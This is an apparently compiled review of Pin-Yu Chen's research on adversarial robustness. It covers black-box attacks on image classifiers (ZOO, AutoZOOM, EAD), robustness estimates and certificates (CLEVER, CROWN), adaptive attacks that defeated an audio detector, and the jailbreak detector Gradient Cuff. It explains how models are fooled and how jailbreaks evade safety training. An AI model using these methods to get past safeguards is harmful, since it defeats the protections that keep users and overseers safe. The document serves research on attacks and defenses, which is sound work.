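# Pin-Yu Chen's research on the adversarial robustness of deep learning models

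## How neural networks are fooled, and Chen's early attacks

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model performs under the worst change an attacker may make. A model can perform well on average and still do badly under attack. For example, image-recognition programs with excellent test scores mislabel pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Pin-Yu Chen, a research scientist at IBM, has studied such failures since 2017, first in programs that label images and later in language models. Almost all of Chen's papers on the subject have co-authors.

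Chen earned his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan in 2016. Much of his work there concerned communication networks and graphs, but he was already studying how systems hold up under attack. *Pin-Yu Chen's Webpage* lists a 2014 article with Alfred Hero on attacks against a network's most central nodes, and a 2015 article with Shin-Ming Cheng on defending networks against random and deliberate attack. By 2017 he was at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, where he is now a principal research scientist, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's page *Pin-Yu Chen*. In 2023 he received the Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young AI researchers.

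### Classifiers, gradients and the size of a change

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The image classifiers in Chen's early papers take a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in each color channel, and return a confidence score for every class. The class with the highest score is the answer. The network computes the scores through layers of arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels its practice pictures correctly.

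A gradient lists how fast an output rises or falls as each input number changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the picture, and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that favors a wrong answer. Repeating this step can produce an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gives a wrong output. A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong class, is harder than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong class.

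What the attacker knows and may change makes up the threat model. With white-box access the attacker sees the weights and can compute gradients exactly; with black-box access the attacker sees only outputs. The permitted size of the change is also part of the threat model, and here researchers mostly use three norms. If δ is the list of differences between the altered picture and the original, then:

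- the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|δᵢ|;
- the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance, √(Σδᵢ²);
- the L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, max|δᵢ|.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm used. Take a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 28 × 28 = 784 gray pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 gives an L1 norm of 235, an L2 norm of 8.4 and an L-infinity norm of 0.3. Turning 20 pixels from black to white gives norms of 20, about 4.5 and 1, respectively. The second change is smaller in L1 and L2 but larger in L-infinity.

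Chen's later work on language models involves fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can also unintentionally affect other behavior.

Safety alignment trains a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on good answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly.

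A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an aligned model answer a request it should refuse. In a 2023 analysis covered in the review *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm, and to safety training that does not cover every domain in which the model is capable.

### ZOO: a gradient from scores alone

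Companies that sell image recognition rarely publish their models' weights. Before 2017, attackers usually got around this by querying the hidden model many times, training a substitute on its outputs, and attacking the substitute with white-box methods. The resulting adversarial examples often failed to fool the original. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) dropped the substitute and estimated the hidden model's gradient directly. The name stands for zeroth-order optimization, which means optimizing a function by estimating its gradient from its values alone.

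Their starting point was a strong white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Given an original picture x₀ and a target class t, that attack looks for a picture x that solves

minimize ‖x − x₀‖₂² + c · f(x, t), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps x close to the original in L2. The second is the attack loss, which is high while the model still prefers some class other than t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner computed f from the network's internal scores, which a black-box attacker cannot see. ZOO computes it from the public confidence scores F(x):

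f(x, t) = max{ max over i ≠ t of log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ₜ , −κ }.

With κ at zero, the loss is positive as long as any class scores higher than the target. Once the target matches the highest of the other classes, the loss stays at zero, and the attack only has to reduce the distance to x₀. A positive κ requires the target to lead by a margin, which helps an example fool other models too. The loss uses logarithms because a well-trained network tends to put nearly all its confidence in one class, and taking logs narrows that gap without changing the order of the classes.

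The gradient is the harder part. Let f now stand for the whole quantity to be minimized, let e be a list with a 1 at one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and let h be a small number. Then the slope at that coordinate is approximately

[f(x + he) − f(x − he)] / 2h.

The attacker brightens one color value of one pixel very slightly, then darkens the original value by the same amount, and compares the two results. The error in the estimated slope shrinks with the square of h. The error doesn't have to be tiny, because some successful white-box attacks use only the sign of each slope.

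Each coordinate requires two queries. Inception-v3, the large classifier in these experiments, takes color pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates, so one full gradient estimate takes 536,406 queries. If each query takes ten milliseconds and they run one after another, a single step takes about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

ZOO reduces the number of queries in two ways. It updates a random batch of 128 coordinates at a time, using 256 queries, so the attack starts to make progress long before the attacker has measured every slope. The attacker also designs the change as a 32 × 32 color image, which has only 3,072 coordinates, and enlarges it to full size before adding it to the picture. A space that small may contain no successful attack, so for hard cases ZOO gradually moves to finer grids and concentrates on the regions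 where earlier changes were largest.

One hard case was a picture of a bagel, which Inception-v3 classified correctly with 97 percent confidence. ZOO had to change the label to "grand piano", which began at 0.0006 percent. It first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, when "grand piano" narrowly ranked first with a little over 0.6 percent. Without the gradual move to finer grids, the attack never succeeded.

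The table compares the success rates of the faster of ZOO's two versions, the white-box attack, and the better of two substitute-model attacks. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

| Pictures and goal | White-box attack | ZOO | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 40.6% |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 26.7% |
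| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 11.5% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% | 88.9% | not practical |

On small images, then, hiding the weights gave almost no protection. The ImageNet result was less clear, because ZOO's changes were about three times as large in L2 as the white-box attack's. But Chen and colleagues had limited each ZOO attack on ImageNet to 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries, fewer than a single full gradient estimate would have required.

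### AutoZOOM: fewer queries

Millions of queries for a targeted attack is still a lot, and a service could notice them or charge for them. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, a paper on which Chen was a co-author, warned that inefficient attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Their main change was to stop measuring coordinates separately. AutoZOOM picks a random direction u of length 1, nudges the whole picture by a small amount β along it, and uses

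g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u

as its estimate of the gradient, where b is a scaling constant. This takes two queries however large the picture is.

A single estimate of this kind is poor, since a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the true gradient. For small β, though, the average over all directions points along the gradient, so many steps that each use few queries still move in roughly the right direction overall. An attacker could reduce the noise by averaging q directions at every step, but Tu and colleagues derived a bound on the squared error which shows that this helps little early on. With a well-chosen b, the main factor in the bound is about 1 when q is small, and falls only to about 1/2 as q grows without limit. AutoZOOM therefore uses one direction until the attack first succeeds, then averages over several to make the change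 less visible. The benefit levels off at about four directions.

On 50 ImageNet pictures with random targets, ZOO succeeded 76 percent of the time and needed an average of 2,226,405 queries to reach a first success. AutoZOOM succeeded every time and needed 13,525 queries, 99.4 percent fewer. Its first successes were about three times more distorted per pixel, but the reduction in queries was nearly the same when both attacks had to meet a common distortion limit. Tu and colleagues report a reduction of at least 93 percent across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though their own results include one CIFAR-10 setting at 92 percent.

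Most of this gain seems to come from the random directions, since ZOO searched the same reduced space in this comparison. AutoZOOM's best version also uses a small neural network, trained beforehand on other pictures, to expand the compact change to full size, but replacing that network with plain image enlargement raised AutoZOOM's average only to 14,229 queries. The reduced space is still necessary. In theory the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, and without the reduction AutoZOOM could not break the ImageNet classifier within 200,000 queries.

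Both attacks need the model's confidence scores, so they don't work against a service that returns only the top label. Other black-box attacks need only labels, but they take more queries.

### EAD and a defense built for another norm

ZOO and AutoZOOM vary what the attacker can see. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, went back to white-box access and varied how the attacker measures a change. Their attack solves

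minimize c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Here β is the weight on a new L1 penalty. Setting β to zero gives the Carlini–Wagner attack. The method is called "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks" because statisticians call a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties an elastic net.

The new L1 term makes the attack change fewer pixels, but by larger amounts. A squared penalty is close to zero for a very small change (0.01 squared is 0.0001), so a pure L2 attack can spread faint noise over much of the picture. An L1 penalty is proportional to the size of the change. After each gradient step, EAD restores any pixel that has moved by β or less to its original value and moves the others back by β. On ImageNet both attacks always succeeded, but EAD cut the average L1 norm from 232 to 69, while the L2 norm rose from 0.7 to 1.6 and the L-infinity norm from 0.03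 to 0.24.

That trade made EAD a natural test for the leading defense of the time. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained a network on adversarial examples generated afresh during training, choosing the weights θ to

minimize the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y, θ) ],

where J is the training loss and y the correct label. The inner maximum is the worst change within an L-infinity limit of ε. Madry's group approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps toward higher loss and clips the result back inside the limit. This was the only defense that had proved even somewhat robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, according to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018). The group then invited outsiders to attack its MNIST network, on condition that no pixel moved by more than 0.3.

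In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) removed the 0.3 limit. They built adversarial examples against three undefended networks and tested them on the defended one, using 1,000 test digits. In targeted attacks, EAD fooled the defended network 98.5 percent of the time. PGD, also without the limit, succeeded 68.5 percent of the time at its best setting, and its perturbations had twice the L1 norm. In untargeted attacks, both methods succeeded close to 100 percent of the time.

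EAD's 98.5 percent success rate comes from examples with a large confidence margin κ, and so with fairly heavy changes. The images Sharma and Chen used to show that the changes were hard to see had a much smaller margin, at which EAD succeeded only 27.4 percent of the time when targeted and 39.9 percent when untargeted. The L1 penalty explains only part of the high success rate, since the older L2 attack, which was also free of the limit, reached 92.9 percent in the targeted test. The penalty made the most difference for the faint examples, where the L2 attack succeeded 1.1 percent of the time.

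Madry and colleagues had trained their network against changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, but even in EAD's faintest examples, the most altered pixel changed by 0.8 or more on average. These results therefore don't refute their work. They show that a defense holds only for the threat model it was built for, and a real attacker need not stay within that model. Sharma and Chen argued that the L-infinity limit was a poor measure of what people can see, because a few strongly altered pixels may disturb a viewer less than faint noise everywhere.

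Raising the limit does not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with ε at 0.4, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98 percent to 11.35 percent, which is what a network scores on MNIST by labeling every picture "1". At 0.5, failure is almost certain because the attacker can turn any black-and-white picture uniform gray. Training on a mixture of norms is more promising. Chen and colleagues tried a modest version on MNIST, adding both L1-based and L2-based adversarial examples to the training data. The L2 attack still succeeded every time, but it needed changes about 27 percent larger in L2 than before.

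## Measuring robustness and proving it

An attack can prove that a network has a weakness but not that it has none, because a better attack may succeed where one fails. One common reason attacks fail is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients are useless to the attacker but the network is still just as easy to fool. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), seven of the defenses at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on this effect.

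A defender wants to know the size of the smallest change that alters the label of a given picture. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on this size. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.6, the minimum is 0.6 or less. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated size alters the label, so it gives a lower bound. A robustness score is only an estimate and may be larger or smaller than the true minimum.

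Computing the minimum exactly is NP-complete for the most common kind of network, so no known method is fast in every case. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an exact method, could take several hours on one example for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons.

### CLEVER: an estimate from sampled gradients

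Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a paper on which Chen was a co-author, proposed a score that requires no attack and works on large networks. They named it CLEVER, for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". It starts from the margin between the class c that the network assigns to a picture x₀ and some other class j:

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

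where f_c and f_j are the network's scores for the two classes. Class j can overtake c only after g falls to zero. A Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply g can change, so that a change δ moves g by at most L‖δ‖. It follows that

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖,

and the right side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g(x₀)/L. If the margin is 2 and the constant is 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can make class j win. Repeating this for every other class and taking the smallest result gives a radius within which the label is safe.

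The constant only has to hold within some radius R of the picture, and it equals the largest gradient norm of g in that region. This is the L2 norm of the gradient for L2 changes and the L1 norm for L-infinity changes, because every pixel can move at once in the latter case. With the exact constant, the resulting radius would be a certificate. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 coordinates, too many for an exhaustive search, and the largest gradient norm in a random sample is usually below the true maximum.

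Weng and colleagues used extreme value theory to extrapolate from the sample. If the maximum of many independent draws approaches a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. CLEVER samples 1,024 random points around the picture and keeps the largest gradient norm. It repeats this 500 times, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and uses the fitted upper end as L. This requires computing 512,000 gradients for each picture and target class.

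On ImageNet pictures with random target classes, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 0.647 to fool the ResNet-50 network and 0.595 to fool Inception-v3. The average CLEVER scores were 0.299 and 0.466, below the attack's figures, as lower bounds should be. Individual scores were less reliable. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the change the attack had found on 15 to 25 percent of pictures, depending on the choice of target. Those scores were wrong as lower bounds, though mostly by small amounts.

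### Goodfellow's staircase

CLEVER can also make larger errors. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a network that first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit. This hardly changes the picture, and the network remains easy to fool. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a randomly chosen point is almost surely zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and rates it highly robust.

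CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The ramps can be so narrow that sampling almost never lands on one. If masking cuts the sampled constant in the example above from 4 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.5 to 5, although the network is no harder to fool.

Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round all numbers, so flat stretches can arise by accident, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. "An estimate of a bound is not a bound," he wrote. He acknowledged that a user who knows about the masking might be able to correct for it.

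Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, who know what steps their network contains. Designers can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which applies the rounding step to the picture as usual but ignores it when computing the gradient. Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two masking steps, and neither inflated the scores. With random targets, the average score was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 when they cut the color depth from eight bits to three, and 0.278 when they applied JPEG compression.

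Goodfellow had established that CLEVER is not a lower bound and can fail silently. Weng and colleagues showed that a designer can handle a known masking step. Their claim that this "safely eliminated" the concern is too strong, because the remedy doesn't help with unnoticed masking. Later in 2018, Zhang and colleagues, including Weng and Chen, wrote that CLEVER "is not a certified lower bound".

### CROWN: a proof from straight lines

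The same paper introduced CROWN, which does produce certificates. Most of these networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), so it passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Without the bend at zero, the whole network would be a linear function, and a simple formula would give its lowest value over all permitted changes. CROWN encloses each bend between two straight lines and works with the lines instead.

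If a unit's input x can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, its output is 0 at one end and 3 at the other. The line through those two points, 0.75(x + 1), stays on or above the ReLU over that range. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1 if it passes through the origin. CROWN chooses slope 1 when the range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and slope 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here the lower line is x, and the area is 0.5. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gave both lines a slope of 0.75, which leaves an area of 1.5. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation.

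CROWN then carries the lines back through the network. Suppose that the margin between two classes is

1.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

with x again between −1 and 3. To find a value that the margin can't fall below, CROWN replaces the ReLU with the plus sign by its lower line, x, and the one with the minus sign by its upper line, which works out as 0.5(x + 1). The margin is then at least 1 + 0.5x, which is never less than 0.5, so the label is safe. A cruder method that tracks only the range of each unit would subtract the second unit's highest output, 2, from the first unit's lowest, 0. It would get −0.5 and prove nothing. The true minimum is 1.5, so CROWN also loses some precision.

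In a deeper network, each x is a weighted sum of units in the layer before, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only the pixels remain. It must first find each unit's input range, which it does by the same method, one layer at a time. A search then finds the largest size of change for which the margin stays positive against every other class.

On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify changes 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin could, though it took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. On an MNIST network the gain was about 20 percent. CROWN also works with smoothly curved activation functions, and it can handle more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. But the certified changes were tiny. For the CIFAR-10 network they averaged 0.0017 in L-infinity, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary digital picture.

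CROWN had been tested on networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in the picture. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which Chen also co-wrote, kept the bounds as filters instead of expanding them into huge tables of weights. The method ran up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin and 11 times faster than CROWN, with similar or better bounds. It also covered other common components, such as the pooling layers that shrink a picture and the shortcuts that let a signal skip layers.

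### Alpha-beta-CROWN and the verification contest

Other researchers, notably Huan Zhang, developed CROWN into a program called alpha-beta-CROWN. CROWN used a fixed rule to set the slopes of the lower lines, but the "alpha" part adjusts them by gradient ascent to get the best final bound. If the bound is still too weak, the program picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, and the "beta" part builds the condition on the input's sign into the bound. In principle, enough splits can settle any question about a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with every split.

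The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN won the award for the highest total score at VNN-COMP (2021), an annual contest for neural-network verifiers. Chen was not on the team. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the program also won in 2026. It scored 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track and settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

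The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each of the 24 sets of questions was worth up to 100 points, and alpha-beta-CROWN lost only 56 points in all, so it must have settled at least some of the questions about VGG-16. The contest also included two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Engineers can now use alpha-beta-CROWN from MATLAB, a common engineering package. MathWorks' example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* checks networks that steer aircraft away from collisions.

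Even mid-sized networks trained to be certifiable can take too long to check. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organizers, trained six such convolutional networks and gave alpha-beta-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per picture. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 pictures, including 14 percent of the pictures for one network. Certified networks are also less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 8/255 (eight brightness levels), labeled 57 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the program could certify only 35 percent.

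### Accuracy and robustness in 18 ImageNet models

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), including Chen, examined whether more accurate models are generally less robust. They attacked 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers from seven design families. They used the same 1,000 pictures throughout, excluded those that a model already mislabeled, and measured how large a change each attack needed. They also computed CLEVER scores on 100 of the pictures.

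The more accurate models were generally easier to fool. For an attack with random targets, the average L-infinity change roughly followed

0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate).

AlexNet, from 2012, mislabels 43.1 percent of ImageNet pictures, and the formula gives 0.038 as the change needed to fool it. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 models, mislabels 17.3 percent, and the formula gives 0.011. Halving the error rate lowers the needed change by 0.02. Su and colleagues suggested this may be because a model that can tell similar dog breeds apart has to be sensitive to small details, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

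Su and colleagues fitted the formula to just six of the 18 models, those that no other model beat on both accuracy and robustness, so it describes the best available trade-off rather than a typical model. Some of the rest did badly on both. MobileNet-0.50, a small model, mislabels about 41 percent of pictures and was still among the easiest to fool. A model's design family affected its robustness more than its size did. The family also affected how well adversarial examples carried over between models. Examples made on VGG models fooled most of the others, while those from other families usually worked only within their own.

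*On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) cites these results in support of a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The results alone can't establish one, because the 18 models were standard classifiers built for accuracy, so they don't show what happens when designers also train for robustness. Kaulen's six networks provide some evidence on that, but it is mixed. Training a CIFAR-10 network to withstand changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered its ordinary accuracy from 84 to 57 percent. But on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a wider network had slightly higher ordinary accuracy (41.9 percent, up from 41.2) and certified accuracy (28.4 percent, up from 27.8).

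### GREAT Score: robustness over a whole distribution

CLEVER and CROWN assess one picture at a time, and an average over a test set depends on which pictures are in it. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, instead used a generative model, a program that produces new pictures of a requested class, to stand in for the whole range of pictures a classifier might meet. They ran the classifier once on each generated picture x of class c and computed

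√(π/2) · max{ f_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(x), 0 },

where the f values are confidences between 0 and 1. A picture with confidence 0.8 in the right class and 0.1 in the runner-up scores 1.25 × 0.7, or about 0.88, and a mislabeled picture scores zero. GREAT Score is the average, usually over 500 pictures. It needs only the classifier's outputs, and it took between 1/800 and 1/2,000 of the time of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

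GREAT Score is not, in general, a certified lower bound on the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier, although Li and colleagues call it one. If a designer multiplies all of a network's internal scores by ten before converting them to confidences that add up to 1, every picture keeps its label and the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the confidence gaps widen, so GREAT Score can rise toward 1.25 for every correctly labeled picture. The proof relies on a theorem that limits how steep a function can be once it is averaged over random noise, and the classifier isn't averaged in that way. In a check on 20 generated pictures, the scores did stay below the changes the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

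Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that applies because each picture's score lies between 0 and 1.25, shows that an average over 500 pictures could be off by as much as about 0.08 because of sampling, at 95 percent confidence. The paper's own theorem gives a much looser margin of 0.8, which is more than any of the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers scored before calibration.

The score is more useful for ranking models. On those 17 classifiers, its rank correlation with RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, was 0.66 (1 would mean an identical order). Calibration raised this to 0.90, but it rescales the classifiers' outputs until the ranking best matches the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the calibrated score is no longer independent of attacks. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.8 across only five models.

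Because the method needs neither weights nor real photographs, Li and colleagues could also test six online services that guess a person's gender from a picture of their face. All six scored lower on generated faces with glasses than on those without. BetaFace, for example, scored 0.547 with glasses and 0.973 without. They checked the pattern on another service, DeepFace, with a black-box attack. Its accuracy under attack was 65.8 percent for faces with glasses and 89.0 percent for faces without.

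## Detecting hostile inputs, from audio clips to prompts

A developer can try to detect and refuse hostile inputs instead of making the model more robust. Chen has worked on such detectors since 2018, first for speech recordings and later for language model prompts.

### A speech detector and its refutation

By adding faint noise to a recording, an attacker can make a speech recognizer transcribe it as a phrase of the attacker's choice. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018), co-authored by Chen, proposed a simple detector that transcribes the first half of a clip on its own and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript.

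A speech recognizer transcribed one ordinary clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps", so one word in six differed. It transcribed an altered clip as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half alone as "thes on adequate", which matches none of the first three words. Recognizers use the surrounding sounds to work out each word, and the attacker had tuned the noise for the whole clip, so half of the noise doesn't produce half of the phrase.

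Yang and colleagues measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random altered clip as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored 0.930 on one collection of speech and 0.936 on another, while a small neural network trained for the same job scored 0.645 and 0.712. The detector also caught every sample from CommanderSong, an attack that hides voice commands in music.

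Yang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense. Such attacks succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against three simpler defenses: rounding the sound levels, smoothing them and lowering the sampling rate. Against the detector, one attack worked on 2 percent of clips and another failed completely. A third lowered the detector's AUC to 0.607 when the attacker knew what fraction of the clip the detector would transcribe. Choosing that fraction at random raised the AUC to between 0.785 and 0.889, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version was robust.

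In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them, including the random version of the speech detector. Every clip they tested against it produced the chosen phrase and escaped detection. In the median clip, the largest change to the audio was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, about 12 percent more than the 41 units needed without a detector.

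The attacks' low success rate in the original evaluation was a warning sign that they weren't working properly. Yang and colleagues had set no limit on how much noise the attacker could add, so the attacks should always have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the original recording. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the design of one attack looked almost exactly right, and they suspected a problem in how it had been carried out. They couldn't confirm this because Yang and colleagues had not released the attack's code.

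### From adversarial examples to prompts

In a talk in October 2025, Chen (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Safety Risks for Generative AI*, told a workshop that "we don't need to build AI safety guardrails from scratch". His argument was that many risks of language models and image generators have older counterparts, so the older methods should carry over. The slides pair adversarial examples with "problematic prompts". A paper that he first released in 2025 and revised for a 2026 workshop has a slightly longer list:

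| Older problem | Counterpart in generative AI |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Jailbreak prompts |
| Poisoned training data and hidden triggers (backdoors) | Biased or malicious instructions in fine-tuning data |
| Performing well on unfamiliar kinds of data | Alignment that extends beyond the training examples |
| Reprogramming, which adapts a fixed model to a new task by transforming its inputs and outputs | Prompt injection, which uses text in the input to make a model break its instructions |

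The first pair is the closest, since in both cases an attacker searches for an input that makes a trained model fail. But some older tools, such as CROWN's certificates, need a measure of distance between inputs and a correct label. Prompts have no natural measure of distance, and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

The 2026 paper deals with the second difficulty through what Chen calls computational safety, the set of safety problems that researchers can state as a hypothesis test. For jailbreaks, the null hypothesis is that a prompt is legitimate, and the alternative is that it is an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. The detector computes a number, the test statistic, from the prompt and raises an alarm if it is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also stops more legitimate prompts.

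Scoring such a test requires knowing which hypothesis was true. In most of signal processing this is well defined. For example, an aircraft either was or wasn't present when the radar took its reading. For a language model it depends on context, so Chen adds a judge, a function that takes the prompt and the answer and returns 1 or 0 in place of the truth. The judge may be a list of phrases such as "I cannot", or it may be another AI model. Both kinds make mistakes, so a reported detection rate depends partly on the judge. A phrase list can count an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes and then complies, and an AI judge can be biased or hallucinate.

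Chen lists six problems that fit this form, including whether a fine-tuning update damages a model's alignment and whether an AI wrote a given text. He worked with Xiaomeng Hu and Tsung-Yi Ho on RADAR, an AI-text detector trained against a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. RADAR's AUC stayed at about 0.86 when GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in training, paraphrased the test texts. The AUC of DetectGPT, an earlier method, fell from 0.864 to 0.434, which is worse than chance.

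### Gradient Cuff

The same three researchers built the jailbreak detector that best shows how the older methods carried over. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, started from the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. They defined the refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse. To estimate it, they ask the model for N answers and compute

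f = 1 − (number of refusals) / N.

Despite its name, the refusal loss is high when the model is likely to answer. A response counts as a refusal if it contains any of a short list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

The detector has two stages. The first rejects any prompt for which f is below 0.5, which means that the model refused more than half the time. Many jailbreaks pass this stage because they were written to get answers. The second stage relies on how f responds to small changes in the input. Hu and colleagues found that the model often goes back to refusing a jailbreak after such a change, while f stays close to 1 for an ordinary request.

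A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. This lets the detector nudge a prompt without rewriting it. The detector wants the gradient of f with respect to the embeddings, but it can't calculate the gradient directly because a phrase list has no slope. It uses zeroth-order estimation instead, as ZOO and AutoZOOM did. It draws P random vectors u₁ to u_P and computes

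g = Σᵢ [f(E + μuᵢ) − f(E)] / μ · uᵢ,

where E stands for the prompt's embeddings, μ is 0.02, and E + μuᵢ means adding the same small vector to every token. Suppose the model answers the original prompt ten times out of ten but a nudged copy only four times. Then f falls from 1 to 0.4, and the slope in that direction is −0.6/0.02, or −30. If the length of g is above a threshold, the detector rejects the prompt. Hu and colleagues set the threshold on a separate set of ordinary prompts so that the detector would refuse at most 5 percent of them.

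With N and P both at 10, a full check takes 10 × 11 = 110 queries, while a prompt that fails the first stage takes only 10. Unlike AutoZOOM, the detector decides after one estimate, so extra directions help more. In one experiment, raising the budget from 10 to 40 queries improved detection by 13.7 percentage points when the extra queries went to more directions, and by 2.6 points when they went to more answers per direction.

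Hu and colleagues tested the detector on two small models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They took 100 harmful requests, disguised them with six jailbreak methods, and used 100 ordinary requests for comparison. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the protected model refused.

| Defense | LLaMA-2, hostile | LLaMA-2, ordinary | Vicuna, hostile | Vicuna, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
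| Gradient Cuff | 88.3 | 2.2 | 74.3 | 3.4 |
| Gradient Cuff, first stage only | 69.8 | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| SmoothLLM (combines answers to scrambled copies) | 76.3 | 0.4 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity filter (rejects improbable text) | 73.2 | 5.2 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Erase-and-Check (checks copies with parts removed) | 86.5 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA-Guard (a separately trained classifier) | 76.0 | 4.0 | 77.3 | 4.0 |

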